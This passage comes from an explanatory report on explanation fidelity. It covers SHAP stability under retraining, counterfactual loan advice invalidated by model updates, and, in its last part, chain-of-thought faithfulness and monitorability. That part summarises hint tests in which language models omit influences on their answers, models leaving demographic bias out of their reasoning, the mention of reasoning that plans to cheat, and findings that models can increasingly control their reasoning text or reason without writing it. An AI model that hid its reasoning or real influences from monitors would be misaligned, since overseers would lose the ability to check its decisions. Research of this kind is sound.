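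Ozechi warns in his conclusion that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of fidelity, but his results do not show this happening. The static model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same four windows. Anyone monitoring detection would have seen a much larger decline than the one in fidelity, and Ozechi writes in his discussion that the two fell together.

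The study covers one dataset, one kind of detector and one explanation method, and the results could differ for others. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) used a fraud dataset with the same number of transactions and found that SHAP values were highly faithful for boosted trees but did poorly for an LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences.

### How much retraining alone changes attributions

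Madhyastha and Jain (2019) found in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* that changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, can change three types of model explanation. The amount of change matters for monitoring because an alarm is useless if ordinary retraining sets it off.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost identically. In the SHAP rankings, the customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, but one input from the middle of the list took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9775, so a high overall score doesn't rule out large shifts in the ranks of some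 inputs.

Correlated inputs are a common cause of such swaps. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If debt and recent credit applications carry similar information, a tiny difference decides which one the first tree uses. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that this input then keeps a slight advantage in later trees and ends up with most of the attributed importance. In the paper's tests, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of any method.

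In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 models on each. They report that in 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs swapped order in the attribution ranking in more than 10% of the models. A dataset counts toward the 68% even if its only such pair is unimportant, so the figure gives little indication of how often the top of the ranking changes.

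Their loan simulation is closer to the lender's problem. It had five correlated income inputs and 25 models, and for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. The simulation's setup makes such swaps likely. In real data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, they found three correlated pairs of inputs but no unstable rankings, because one input in each pair clearly mattered more than the other.

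Small changes in the data have a similar effect. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, retrained neural networks on credit applications after adding slight random noise, starting from the same initial weights each time. On average, 70% of an applicant's top five SHAP inputs stayed in the top five with the same sign, but all five did so for only 9% of applicants. With SmoothGrad, which averages the model's sensitivity over many slightly altered copies of a case, all five did so for 90% of applicants. The researchers did not test whether SmoothGrad's steadier explanations were also more faithful.

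How much the top-five inputs change after retraining also depends on the type of model. Balfaqih and Arief measured overlap by dividing the number of inputs that two top-five lists share by the number that appear on either list. Two lists with four inputs in common score 4/6, or 0.67. Across retrainings on different random portions of the freight data, the average overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and only 0.38 for a small neural network. Yet the network's explanations passed the intervention test, so they described each retrained version reasonably well even though the versions differed.

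Explanations can vary even if nobody retrains the model. Many SHAP programs estimate an input's contribution by filling in the other inputs from a random sample of records, so a new sample gives different estimates. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times with samples of 100 records. For one neural network trained on credit data, the top input differed in 42.9% of pairwise comparisons between runs.

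Summarising the training data into clusters instead of sampling it made the explanations much steadier but often less accurate. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features in 89% of the cluster-based explanations differed substantially from those in a reference calculated with the full training data, compared with 6% for explanations based on random samples.

### Setting an alarm threshold

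*A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* illustrates the risk of interpreting shifts in feature attributions without a measured noise level. The researchers trained a new model on each successive window of network-intrusion data and introduced artificial drift at window 5. They report that SHAP values gave early warning because they had already shifted at window 3. But there was no artificial drift at window 3, so the shift was more likely ordinary variation between models or batches of data.

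To measure how much the top-five overlap varies by chance, the lender could retrain the spring model 20 times on the spring data, with different seeds and random subsets of loans. Suppose the overlap between pairs of these models is usually between 0.67 and 1. An overlap of 0.67 after the autumn update would then be within the normal range, but an overlap of 0.25 would be cause for alarm. The lender can measure the chance variation in fidelity by applying the spring model's explanations to the 20 retrained models.

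Caraker and colleagues suggest a cheaper check with five models. For two inputs, the team finds the average difference in importance, d, and its standard deviation across the models, s, and calculates:

Z = |d| / (s / √M)

M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the team treats the two inputs as tied. With d = 2, s = 4 and M = 5, Z is 1.1, so the lender should not claim that either input matters more.

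This check has a flaw for anyone who uses a single model, because Z measures confidence in the average ranking across models. With 25 models and the same d and s, Z rises to 2.5 and the inputs no longer count as tied. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, about 31% of individual models would still rank them in the opposite order. The lender's letters depend on one model's ranking, so the share of retrained models that reverse the order is a more direct guide.

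### Evidence from systems in use

There is little evidence from live systems, and most of it concerns whether attributions are stable. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes how, in October 2019, a monitoring service alerted a Google engineer that one input had become less important in a content recommendation model. The models he works on serve billions of users, so attribution monitoring is feasible at a very large scale. But this kind of monitor detects changes in attributions, so it would miss attributions that had been wrong from the start.

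Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar monitor. According to its *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, customers can set an alert for when attributions drift past a threshold, but AWS plans no new features for the wider monitoring service.

Other studies use real-world data without monitoring a live model's fidelity. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* retrospectively applied SHAP values to hospital emergency visits during the first wave of COVID-19. In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), a study of an industrial process, the order of the most important inputs stayed nearly the same through successive model updates, despite drift. Those updates adapted the existing model instead of training a new one, which may have helped keep the order stable. Meyer and colleagues found that models stay closer to the original when developers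 fine-tune them.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* draws on a larger study that evaluated the fidelity of open-source explanation tools and tools from seven financial technology companies. It compares tools for consumer lending and does not follow a deployed model over time. None of these sources describes repeating an intervention test on a deployed model, so it remains unknown how long attributions stay faithful in practice.

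## Keeping advice to affected people valid after model updates

The lender told the loan applicant from the earlier example that two fewer credit applications in six months would have raised her score from 540 to the required 580. She makes no credit applications for six months, then reapplies for the loan, and the lender refuses her again. The lender has since retrained its model, and her score under the new version is 565.

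Ferrario and Loi (2020) named this kind of failure an "unfortunate counterfactual event" in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*. Everything in her letter was correct when the lender sent it, but even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one version of the model. Routine retraining produces new versions, and a borrower's request to delete personal data can too.

### Measuring whether advice still works

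A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant an advised profile, the inputs she would have after following the advice. The advice is valid if the model accepts that profile. Proximity is how close the profile is to her original one, a rough measure of the effort involved. Plausibility is how closely the profile resembles those of real people who got the outcome she wants. A model might accept someone who works ten hours a week and earns $200,000, but that profile is implausible because hardly anyone in the lender's records has both those hours and that income.

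Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, calculate the share of issued advice that is still valid at time t as:

Val(t) = (1 / |A(t)|) × Σ 1[fₜ(x′ᵢ) = c′ᵢ]

A(t) is the set of people whose advice is still active, x′ᵢ is person i's advised profile, c′ᵢ is the decision the advice was meant to produce, and fₜ is the model in use at time t. The square bracket counts as 1 if the model gives that decision and 0 if it doesn't. If the lender has 1,000 letters outstanding and a new model would accept 820 of the advised profiles, validity is 0.82. The lender can calculate this before deploying the new model, without waiting for anyone to repay a loan.

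Kostrzewa and colleagues remove a person from A(t) once the current model would accept her original application, because she no longer needs advice. This makes sense if she has changed nothing. But if she has already changed her finances, a new model could accept her old profile and refuse her new one, and the formula would not count this as a failure.

*Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recourse reliability, the acceptance rate among people who reached the score they were told to reach. A lender can only measure this once people reapply, so validity gives an earlier warning.

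### Early evidence that retraining invalidates advice

Ferrario and Loi suggested adding every advised profile to the next model's training data, labelled with the promised outcome, so that the new model would tend to accept those profiles. They acknowledged that this changes the makeup of the training data and doesn't guarantee acceptance, since a model can still misclassify cases it was trained on. The labels are also guesses, because the lender would be training its model to treat these people as good borrowers before any of them had repaid a loan.

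In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how often advice fails. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained the same type of model on a changed dataset and counted how many of those people it would reject even if they had followed the advice. One of their advice methods, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), searches for the profile closest to the person's own that the model accepts.

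On bail records from 1978 and 1980, the second model rejected 98% of that method's advice when it was a logistic regression and 91% when it was a small neural network. It rejected less than 1% when it was a larger neural network or boosted trees. All of these models were at least 94% accurate in both years, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed which ones rejected most of the advice.

The results also varied on German credit data, where the second dataset was a corrected version of the first. With the same method, 4% of the advice became invalid for logistic regression, 24% for boosted trees and 37% for a random forest. This range is too wide for a lender to assume a typical failure rate, so each lender has to test its own model.

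Rawal and colleagues also showed mathematically why cheap advice is fragile. The cheapest advice takes an applicant just past the boundary between refusal and acceptance, so a small move in the boundary is enough to undo it. For a linear model whose whole boundary moves against applicants by a distance δ, they derive:

share of advice invalidated = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average margin by which advised profiles clear the boundary. If they clear the lender's cut-off by 5 points on average and the new model is 10 points stricter, 86% of the advice fails. With an average margin of 20 points, 39% fails, but applicants have to do more to follow the advice. The formula assumes that margins follow an exponential distribution and that the boundary moves equally for everyone. Real retraining moves the boundary less evenly and may even move it in some applicants' favour.

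### When following the advice changes the next model

Advice can also fail because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earning a degree teaches people about software, but GitHub activity is mostly a sign that someone can already program, and tools can fake it. If many rejected applicants use these tools, the next model will learn to ignore GitHub activity, and anyone who followed advice to increase it will have wasted their time.

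The lender's letter has the same weakness. Paying off debt lowers a borrower's monthly costs, which makes default less likely, but a run of credit applications is probably only a symptom of money trouble. Suppose hundreds of people stop applying for credit while their finances stay the same. The first to return to the lender get loans, and some default. Having few recent applications no longer predicts repayment in their records, so the next model, trained on those records, rejects later applicants who followed the same advice.

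König and colleagues call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the best possible updated model would still accept everyone in the group concerned whom the original model would have accepted, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. They proved that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can lose this property in only two ways. It may tell people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or it may tell them to change a cause when the decision or the advice itself depended on an effect.

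In their example of how advice based on real causes can fail, an employer accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. At first, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who in this example tend to be worse at working independently. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of degree holders falls to 43%, and the updated model rejects everyone with a degree.

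Advice that targeted only causes did much better than standard counterfactual advice when König and colleagues tested both on five kinds of simulated data and a model of college admissions. They retrained each model with a third of the data coming from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions example, acceptance among people who followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. Acceptance among people who followed advice limited to causes did not fall in any of the six settings.

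The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so standard methods always recommended changing effects. The 80% figure therefore illustrates how badly such advice can fail and is not an estimate of how often it does. Limiting advice to causes also requires knowing which inputs are causes, and few lenders have a tested causal model of default. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) extends the idea by treating advice and retraining as a single problem, and gives algorithms for finding advice that accounts for how the two interact.

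Competition can invalidate advice even if the scoring model never changes. Suppose a lender can fund only the top 40% of applicants. At most two-thirds of the other 60% could get a loan, and only by displacing everyone who has one now. As applicants improve their scores, the cut-off rises. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) found that advising people to reach the old cut-off produced barely more acceptances than giving no advice.

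Higher targets got more people accepted but required more effort from them. On US income data, Jabbari raised the limit on how much each person could change from 0.25 to 1.5. The share of rejected people who were later accepted rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort required rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A single target for everyone achieved about the same acceptance rate with an effort of 0.61, so personalised targets were not always worth the extra effort.

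Fonseca and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of lending, with ten loans available in each. When about half or more of the rejected applicants followed the advice exactly, and nine or more new applicants arrived each round, recourse reliability fell almost to zero. A lender that funds everyone above a fixed score does not have this problem.

### Advice designed to survive retraining

Robust counterfactuals are meant to stay valid after a model changes. RobX, one such method, slightly alters copies of the profile a person is advised to reach and uses the model to estimate each copy's probability of acceptance. It then subtracts the standard deviation of these probabilities from their average. If the result is too low, RobX moves the advised profile towards a similar training case that the model accepts more securely.

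In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six robust methods with two standard ones on four datasets. For each original neural network, they built 200 changed versions, for instance by using a new random seed, resampling the training data or altering the network's size. The table gives some of their results for a dataset of home-equity credit applications, averaged over all kinds of model change. Distance is the average change per input, measured in units of that input's typical spread.

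| Method | Advice still valid after model change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest accepted case | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Advice that stays valid after model updates usually requires people to make larger changes, but less consistently than Rawal and colleagues' theory suggests. APΔS, which tests an advised profile against many small random changes to the network's parameters, gave advice that required smaller changes than the standard method's and stayed valid far more often. Copying the nearest accepted case required much larger changes than APΔS and still failed more often.

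APΔS did much worse on other data. On breast cancer records, 94% of its advice stayed valid after small parameter changes, but only 11% did after retraining with a new random seed. The small changes altered less than 1% of the networks' predictions on average, while a new seed altered nearly 5%. A guarantee that covers only small parameter changes may therefore be of little use to a lender that retrains from scratch. The guarantee in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) calls for the same caution because it holds for a given size of model change, and a lender rarely knows in advance how large the next change will be.

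Published claims for robust methods also need checking. *RecourseBench* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the results for ROAR, a method that designs advice to stay valid under the worst model change within set limits. Only 36 of 72 measurements came within the project's 15% tolerance. Average validity generally matched the original results, but the measured effort of following the advice often did not.

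RobX did best in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, where at least 99.4% of its advice stayed valid after every kind of model change on every dataset. But all the retrained networks learned from much the same population as the original, so the comparison covers ordinary retraining and not concept drift.

Kostrzewa and colleagues tested RobX under concept drift, using three standard streams of artificial data. They trained a model on 1,000 records, generated advice, and then updated the model as 2,000 more records arrived. In the Rotating Hyperplane stream, the true boundary between the two outcomes rotates steadily. By the end, only 29% of the advice was still valid for logistic regression and 35% for a decision tree that adapts to new data. In the SEA stream, where the drift is milder, 100% and 99% of the advice was still valid.

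The same robust method can keep nearly all its advice valid or lose most of it, depending on how the world changes. A bigger safety margin only delays the problem. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that for any fixed margin, some trend would eventually make the advice invalid, even if the model stayed the same. For example, an applicant might raise her income by the advised $1,000 while rising rents push up her debt. De Toni and colleagues propose basing the advice on a forecast of her circumstances when she reapplies. This can help if the forecast is good, but sudden downturns are hard to forecast.

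### Repairing advice step by step

Kostrzewa and colleagues propose updating old advice as the model changes. In their experiments, the algorithm ran after every ten new records and treated each piece of active advice as follows:

1. It checks whether the current model would accept the person's original profile. If so, it stops maintaining her advice.
2. Otherwise, it checks the advised profile. A repair is triggered if the model rejects this profile or gives it less than a 60% chance of the desired outcome.
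3. It finds a correction direction, a change to the advised profile that should make acceptance more likely.
4. It adds a weaker pull back towards the original profile, so that the advice does not become needlessly demanding.
5. It moves the advised profile a small distance in the combined direction.

There are two ways to find the correction direction. The validity direction is the change estimated to raise the probability of acceptance fastest, found by scoring slightly altered copies of the advised profile and fitting a simple linear model to the scores. The plausibility direction points towards a cluster of similar recent cases that had the desired outcome and that the current model accepts.

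If û is the correction direction and r̂ the direction back to the original profile, both scaled to length 1, the update is:

d = (2û + r̂) / ‖2û + r̂‖

x′ ← x′ + 0.05d

The correction has twice the weight of the pull because, with equal weights, the two can cancel out when they point in opposite directions. Average validity at the end was only 0.79 to 0.85 with equal weights, and doubling the correction's weight raised it to 0.99.

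Suppose the lender measures debt and recent credit applications on scales from 0 to 1. The applicant started with 0.8 for debt and 0.6 for applications, and the letter advised her to bring applications down to 0.3. The new model puts more weight on debt, so the correction lowers debt, while the pull moves applications back towards her original 0.6. After one repair, the advised profile has debt of 0.755 and applications of 0.322. The lender now advises her to pay off some debt and to cut back slightly less on credit applications.

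The table shows results at the end of each stream when the original advice was left unchanged, repaired using the plausibility direction, or replaced by new RobX advice. Each cell gives validity, followed by distance from the original profile.

| Stream and model | Left alone | Repaired | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane, logistic regression | 0.29; 0.50 | 1.00; 0.57 | 1.00; 0.50 |
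| Rotating Hyperplane, adaptive tree | 0.35; 0.58 | 1.00; 0.59 | 0.89; 0.55 |
| Sine, logistic regression | 0.75; 0.49 | 1.00; 0.53 | 1.00; 0.51 |
| Sine, adaptive tree | 0.71; 0.53 | 0.99; 0.56 | 0.99; 0.57 |
| SEA, logistic regression | 1.00; 0.51 | 1.00; 0.51 | 1.00; 0.56 |
| SEA, adaptive tree | 0.99; 0.67 | 1.00; 0.65 | 1.00; 0.69 |

Repair kept nearly all the advice valid, and where the original advice had deteriorated, it added between 0.01 and 0.07 to the distance from the original profile. New advice that copied the nearest accepted case was fully valid at the end, and repaired advice was 1.4 to 2.4 times as far from the original profile as this nearest-case advice. However, repaired advice was more plausible, with 83% to 100% of the most similar recent cases having the desired outcome, compared with 41% to 74% for the nearest-case advice.

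Repair has a weaker advantage over issuing new RobX advice. The new advice was equally valid in five of the six rows, and for logistic regression on the Rotating Hyperplane it also required less of people. But repair was faster. With the adaptive tree on the same stream, 200 rounds of repair took 2.4 seconds, while generating new RobX advice once took 8.4 seconds. The difference could matter to a system that updates its model all day, but a lender that retrains every quarter has time for either method.

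Kostrzewa and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The streams were synthetic, had few inputs and drifted gradually. The true outcome of each case was also available immediately, which matters because the plausibility direction depends on recent outcomes. The lender waits a year or more to learn who repaid, so its repairs would move people towards what a good borrower looked like at least a year ago. The validity direction needs only the current model, although it was slightly less reliable with the adaptive tree.

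### What repair cannot do for someone who has acted

Repairing a profile in the lender's database doesn't help an applicant who still has the old letter. Suppose she followed that letter and now has debt of 0.8 and applications of 0.3. The lender might record 100% of its advice as valid because it has replaced hers with advice to pay off debt, but it will still refuse her when she reapplies.

The algorithm also measures her effort from her profile before she acted. This pulls the advice towards that old profile, so it may relax a condition she has already met while adding one she hasn't. Once she has acted, the lender should ask her what has changed and calculate any new advice from her current profile.

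Telling an affected person about a model update would help if she has not started acting on the earlier advice. If she has already done what it asked, new advice gives her another task. De Toni and colleagues make this point about someone whom a lender advises to get a degree. By the time she graduates, the requirements may have changed, and following new advice will take more time, during which they could change again. Reissuing advice after every update can therefore leave her never meeting the current requirements.

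New advice also does not reverse the second refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting a past one. The applicant may reasonably want to contest the refusal she received after doing what the lender had advised.

### Promising to honour old advice

Only a promise from the lender directly protects the effort an applicant makes to follow its advice. Wachter and colleagues, quoted by Ferrario and Loi, suggested that organisations could agree by contract to give people the outcome they want if they meet the stated terms within a set period. The lender might write: "If you make no credit applications before 1 March and your debt and income stay the same, we will approve this loan." It would then record those terms and check her next application against them, whatever the current model's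 score.

Ferrario and Loi object that promises can become too expensive to keep. In a sudden downturn, a bank that honoured all its old advice might make so many bad loans that it failed. They suggest giving the promise an expiry date, or publishing in advance the conditions that would suspend it, such as a fall in a public economic index beyond a stated level. Outsiders could then check that the bank was not inventing excuses.

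Ferrario and Loi also consider having the bank honour only a fixed proportion of its advice, for instance 90% in normal times and 70% in stated economic conditions. This limits the bank's losses, but an applicant cannot know whether the bank will honour the advice she receives. They therefore recommend disclosing the odds when giving the advice. Fonseca and colleagues similarly propose a letter that gives both a deadline and the estimated chance of success. An honest estimate would help the applicant decide whether to follow the advice, though she would still bear the risk of a change that the lender chose to make.

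In ordinary times, a short promise might cost little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would reject 180 of the lender's 1,000 advised profiles, and a quarter of those 180 people have followed their advice. The lender would have to make 45 loans that its new model would refuse. If 12% of these borrowers defaulted instead of the usual 5%, there would be about three extra defaults. None of the studies here followed real applicants who reapplied, so a lender would need to record how many people act on its letters before setting the length of its promise.

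The cost also depends on the advice. Promising loans to people who merely stop applying for credit may attract borrowers whose finances have not improved, whereas more of those who return after paying off debt should be able to repay. The lender can combine this with robust advice, so that fewer promises conflict with a new model's decisions. Before each update, it can check all outstanding letters against the new model, send new advice to people who have not started following the old advice, and honour the old terms for those who have.

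## Reasoning text as an explanation of language models

Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads applicants' letters and bank statements, then recommends approval or staff review. The attribution tests described so far assume a fixed list of inputs, such as debt and income, and a single score, but a language model has neither. People who want to know why it gave an answer mostly read its reasoning text, also called its chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps it writes before the answer.

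### Why attributions do not carry over easily

Debt means the same thing for every applicant, so the lender can replace it with the median and average the effect over thousands of cases. But a language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 57th token might be "overtime" in one letter and "the" in the next, so it has no median, and a ranking of positions would be meaningless. Deleting words can also leave sentences that no applicant would write, like the impossible shipments in the freight study.

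The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the Shapley formula covers every combination of inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, and a letter of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹. Software can sample combinations or treat each sentence as one input, but the result then depends on the sampling or the grouping. The output is also a string of tokens, each with its own attribution. Even a correct attribution might show only that "overtime" made the word "refer" more likely, and staff would learn little from that about how the model weighed irregular pay.

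Reasoning text seems to offer a way around these problems. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares reasoning text to the working for a hard maths problem. A model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input to the next step. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and institutes.

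They also argue that this text can reveal more than the answer does. If developers reward a model only for its final answers, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning text to look good. The text may then contain things that training discourages in answers, such as a plan to cheat on the task.

### Readable text and faithful text

Reasoning text is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Faithfulness corresponds to explanation fidelity in a scoring model. For example, the lender's language model might refer an applicant to staff and write three sensible sentences about her irregular income, when it would have recommended approval if her letter had contained fewer spelling mistakes. The text is readable and correct about her income, but it is unfaithful because it omits the effect of the spelling mistakes.

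Korbak and colleagues note that a model could in principle give words its own meanings in its reasoning text, so that the text drove the answer but nobody could decode it. They think current models mostly avoid this because they learned to write from human language.

The case for reading a model's reasoning text has two parts. On hard tasks, a model must write down some of its reasoning to finish. On easier tasks, it often writes its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. This tendency is useful to a monitor but offers no guarantee, since a model that can reach an answer without writing may also leave out the reason for it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning for it.

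### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness plants an influence and looks for it in the text:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the text mentions the hint.

faithfulness = switched cases whose text mentions the hint / all switched cases

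Testers should repeat each question, because a language model's answers also vary by chance. The test shows only whether the model leaves out influences like the planted one. For example, a model could mention every professor but never the influence of spelling.

The best-known early results come from a 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in that study often failed to mention the hints that had influenced their answers, with faithfulness as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. Developers have since replaced both models several times.

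*Lie to Me* (2026) applied the test to a range of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One automated grader, a Claude Sonnet model, put overall faithfulness at 69.7%. Another, which combined keyword patterns with a locally run model, put it at 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. Changing the grader between two releases could therefore look like a large change in the model. The increase from 25% also does not show that models have become more faithful, because the models, hints and graders all differed.

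Where the tester looks matters even more. In three of the models, the reasoning text nearly always acknowledged the hint and the answer almost never did:

| Model | Reasoning text acknowledges hint | Answer acknowledges hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These are the extreme cases, and acknowledging a hint is weaker than saying it decided the answer. Still, if the lender's staff see only the final recommendation and its stated reasons, they are reading the text more likely to omit the real influence.

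### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

Korbak and colleagues point out that hint tests usually involve simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested whether the text is more complete on hard problems, using four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. On a difficult diagnosis task that the models needed reasoning text to solve, the patient's sex strongly influenced their diagnoses, but the text almost never mentioned this influence.

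The result fits the theory better than it first appears to. A hard problem forces a model to write down the steps that depend on one another. Leaning towards a disease because the patient is a woman takes no chain of steps, so the model can do it without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues themselves had warned that relevant reasoning could be missing from the text even on hard tasks.

This kind of influence matters most to the lender because it may amount to unlawful discrimination. Staff could look for it by running the same application 200 times with the title "Mr" and 200 times with "Mrs". If the model referred 30% of the first set to staff and 45% of the second, the title would clearly be affecting its recommendations, even though someone who read all 400 texts might find nothing wrong with any of them.

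### From faithfulness to monitorability

Safety researchers often ask a narrower question than whether the text is faithful: can a monitor, usually another language model, use the text to tell what the first model is doing? They call this monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores it by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and passes 80% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it passes no good cases. The paper found that monitors with access to reasoning text did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It described frontier models as generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

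The text may not fully explain the model's decision even when the score is high. For example, a monitor may correctly predict that the lender's model will refer an applicant but be wrong about why.

### What OpenAI found across a model's development

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines which stages of development weaken monitorability. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning text (controllability).

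Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The study measured pretraining by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ))

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Some architecture changes had the same effect as lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could increase controllability, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent.

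Other evidence supports the link with pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing a strong correlation between a model's perplexity and what it can later do without written reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz notes a concern that this pattern is partly a measurement artefact.

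OpenAI itself calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, so the first measure can rise while the text stays as informative as before. But such a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning to solve the problem, so the monitor relies on the model's tendency to do so anyway.

Controllability is harder to interpret. Researchers measure it by telling a model to write its reasoning in a certain way and checking whether it complies, which is different from hiding something unprompted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) separated the kinds of instruction and found that models that were good at leaving things out were sometimes less monitorable, while models that were good at adding things or following a style were mostly more monitorable. A single controllability score combines these abilities,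 so a higher score could go with either lower or higher monitorability.

Findings on how training affects controllability also changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly as models received more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning could raise controllability. The two results may concern different models and kinds of training, but anyone who stopped checking after the March result would have missed the later one.

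### Why each release needs a new test

A better model may need to write less reasoning, so the same update can improve its answers and make its reasoning text a weaker explanation of them. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned with human intentions than its predecessor, but that OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning text was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise; they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing any.

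Astra's architecture also caused a dispute. Hashim recounts a press report that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes the next token. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the report, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used the technique, but he replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

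A lender that uses such a model can rerun the same hint test whenever the model changes, even though it can't settle that dispute. It should keep the questions, hints and grader fixed. It should also run the test on a schedule, since a vendor may update a hosted model without announcing it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the scoring code, which outsiders can build on.

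The faithfulness rate can mislead if the lender doesn't also count the questions on which the model follows a hint without mentioning it. Suppose the old model switches to the hinted answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 210 of them. The new model switches on 100 and mentions the hint in 50. Faithfulness has dropped from 70% to 50%, far more than chance would explain. But the number of questions on which the model switched without mentioning the hint has also dropped, from 90 to 50. The new model follows hints less often, but when it does, its reasoning text is less likely to mention them.

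Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning text than any later model, and that nobody knew about this control at launch because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Keeping old versions available would let developers test them with benchmarks created later.

### The case for preserving reasoning text

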